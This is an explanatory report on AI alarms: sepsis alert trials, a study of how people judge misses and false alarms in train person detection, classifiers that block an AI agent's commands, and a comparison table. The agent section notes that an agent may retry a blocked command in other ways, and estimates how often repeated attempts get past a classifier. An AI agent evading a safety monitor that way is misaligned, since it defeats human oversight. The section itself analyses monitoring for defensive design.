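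The best evidence that alarms speed up treatment comes from randomised trials. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) describes a trial at a Thai hospital in which 68.4% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour with an AI alarm, compared with 60.1% without it. The median time to treatment fell by only four minutes, from 50 to 46. In an American trial with 598 patients, a warning in the health record, combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist, reduced the median from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients in the group with warnings also spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks, compared with 22.5 in the other group. The gain in Thailand may have been smaller because that hospital already treated patients quickly.

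The evidence on deaths is weaker. The TREWS system monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. But nobody assigned patients at random to a fast or slow response. Doctors may have responded sooner to patients with obvious symptoms or later to those with complicated illnesses, which could also affect the death rate. ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert* reports a 14% relative reduction in hospital deaths among patients flagged by a digital alert, and that the alert made early antibiotics more likely.

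Checking a sepsis alarm before acting on it is the better policy, because most alarms are false and staff usually have time to check. Even at Emory, which had the shortest warnings, the alarm came at least 0.7 hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis in three-quarters of the cases it caught. Treatment can still work after that point, whereas a shutdown is too late once a pressure vessel has burst.

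By a rough calculation, a half-hour check before treatment might lead to one extra death for every 2,500 alarms. Suppose 10% of sepsis patients die and each hour of delay raises that rate by a relative 4%, to 10.4%. A half-hour delay then raises it to 10.2%, which is one extra death per 500 sepsis patients. If one alarm in five is true, it takes 2,500 alarms to find those 500 patients. Hospitals should therefore make the check quick, but treating every patient at once would mean giving four out of five of them drugs they probably don't need.

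Romero-Brufau and colleagues argue that a predictive value below 50% can be acceptable when an alarm calls only for a brief assessment. They also warn that staff may become unfamiliar with the response if alarms are too rare.

A hospital can use an AI alarm to call staff to check a patient automatically, without automating the treatment. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study of an alarm that detects when patients are getting worse for any reason and automatically calls a rapid response team. Fewer patients died after hospitals introduced the automatic calls, though this association doesn't prove that the calls were the cause. The approach still makes sense, because a false alarm leads to an unneeded visit from the team but doesn't expose the patient to unnecessary treatment.

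### How people judge misses and false alarms

Before a railway or hospital uses an AI alarm, someone has to decide whether it is good enough. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) examined how people make that judgement. In each of three experiments, 33 participants viewed sequences of ten images taken near railway tracks, in which a simulated AI had marked the people it supposedly detected. Participants rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100.

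In the second experiment, the average rating was 95 when the AI made no mistakes, 79 when it marked an object as a person and 65 when it missed someone. The lower rating for misses makes sense for a train, since a false alarm causes a delay and a miss can kill. In many earlier studies, however, false alarms damaged trust more than misses did. Müller suggests this difference may be because both kinds of mistake were easy to see in this experiment.

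Ratings depended most on where the missed person was. Missing someone on the tracks within 40 metres lowered the rating to 38, while missing someone more than 80 metres away and outside the train's path left it at 80. For people and objects outside the path, participants rated misses significantly lower than false alarms only at distances within 40 metres.

Participants did this even though Müller had told them that the AI's only task was to detect people and that it couldn't judge danger. Their ratings are reasonable as a measure of how much harm a mistake might do. But they could mislead an engineer who wants to know how well the detector works, because the same detector would score worse in images where people stood closer.

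Distance also affects whether the train can stop. A train travelling at 72 kilometres an hour and slowing by one metre per second each second needs 200 metres to stop, so detecting someone on the tracks 40 metres ahead is too late to prevent a collision. At that speed, the misses that matter most are the distant ones, which participants partly forgave. At 18 kilometres an hour in a railway yard, the train needs only 12.5 metres, so a miss at close range may still lead to a collision that braking could have prevented.

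Members of the public made these ratings from still images, without driving a train or responding to an alarm. But the ratings suggest that safety auditors should record how far away each missed person was and whether the train could still have stopped, instead of relying on an overall impression.

### Blocking an AI agent's action

The hazard can also be something an AI system is about to do. An AI agent carries out tasks by itself, for example by running commands on a computer. A second AI model, called a classifier, can check each command before it runs and block any that looks harmful. A false alarm interrupts useful work, and a miss lets a harmful command run.

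The harmful actions such a classifier is meant to block are very rare. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and one in 10,000 is harmful. A classifier that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions and misses 10% of harmful ones would block about ten harmless actions a day and one harmful action about every 11 days. Fewer than 1% of the blocked actions would be harmful.

Unlike a failing plant, though, a blocked command can usually wait, so a slower model or a person can check it with no risk that the harm happens in the meantime. If this second check cleared 95% of the false alarms and wrongly cleared 2% of the harmful actions, false blocks would fall to one every two days, and about 15% of the remaining blocks would be correct, almost the same share as for the plant's alarm.

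The second check helps less if the same misleading text can fool both models. An agent may also try again in a different way after a block. If the classifier had an independent 10% chance of missing each attempt, at least one of five attempts would get through 41% of the time. Repeated blocks should therefore stop the agent until someone has reviewed what it is doing.

### Which response suits which alarm

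The measured alarms differ in how much time they leave and how expensive it is to act on them:

| Alarm | Hazards caught | False alarms | Warning or time available | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 with home and security cameras | 56.2%, counting only well-timed first warnings | In 22.7% of safe videos | About 12 seconds from the first sign in home videos, minus the model's delay | Look at the picture at once |
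| Claude Opus 4.7 with dashcams | 6.2%, counted the same way | In 81.9% of safe videos | About 2.5 seconds from the first sign, minus the model's delay | Don't use these warnings; rely on a dedicated braking system |
| Sound alarm in a stationary car, 2% limit | 88% | 107 an hour, or about one for every four stops | 1.7 seconds before the vehicle comes into view | Wait at the junction without checking |
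| Epic's second sepsis alarm | 60% of the cases it could score | In 4–17% of visits without sepsis | Median of 1.9–10.3 hours, depending on the hospital | Examine the patient, then treat |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because a safe video lasts less than a minute on average and a hospital visit can last days. The definitions of success also differ. The sepsis alarm succeeds if it sounds at any time before the patient meets the criteria, while a video model fails if its first warning comes even slightly too early.

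The sound alarm catches a larger share of hazards than the sepsis alarm, but it leaves no time to check its warnings. It is still useful because waiting at a junction is only a minor inconvenience. If the only response were an emergency stop in moving traffic, the same false alarms would make the sound alarm dangerous.

In a home, a few seconds can decide whether a warning is useful. The infant climbing the cot rail fell about eight seconds after the first visible sign of danger. A model that recognised it immediately but took 3.5 seconds to respond would leave a parent about 4.5 seconds to reach the child, which might be enough from the next room but not from downstairs. A faster model would help that parent even if it were no more accurate.

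A car that braked automatically whenever Claude Opus 4.7 gave a warning would have braked without cause in about four out of five of the safe driving videos, so a fast response alone would not be enough on the road.
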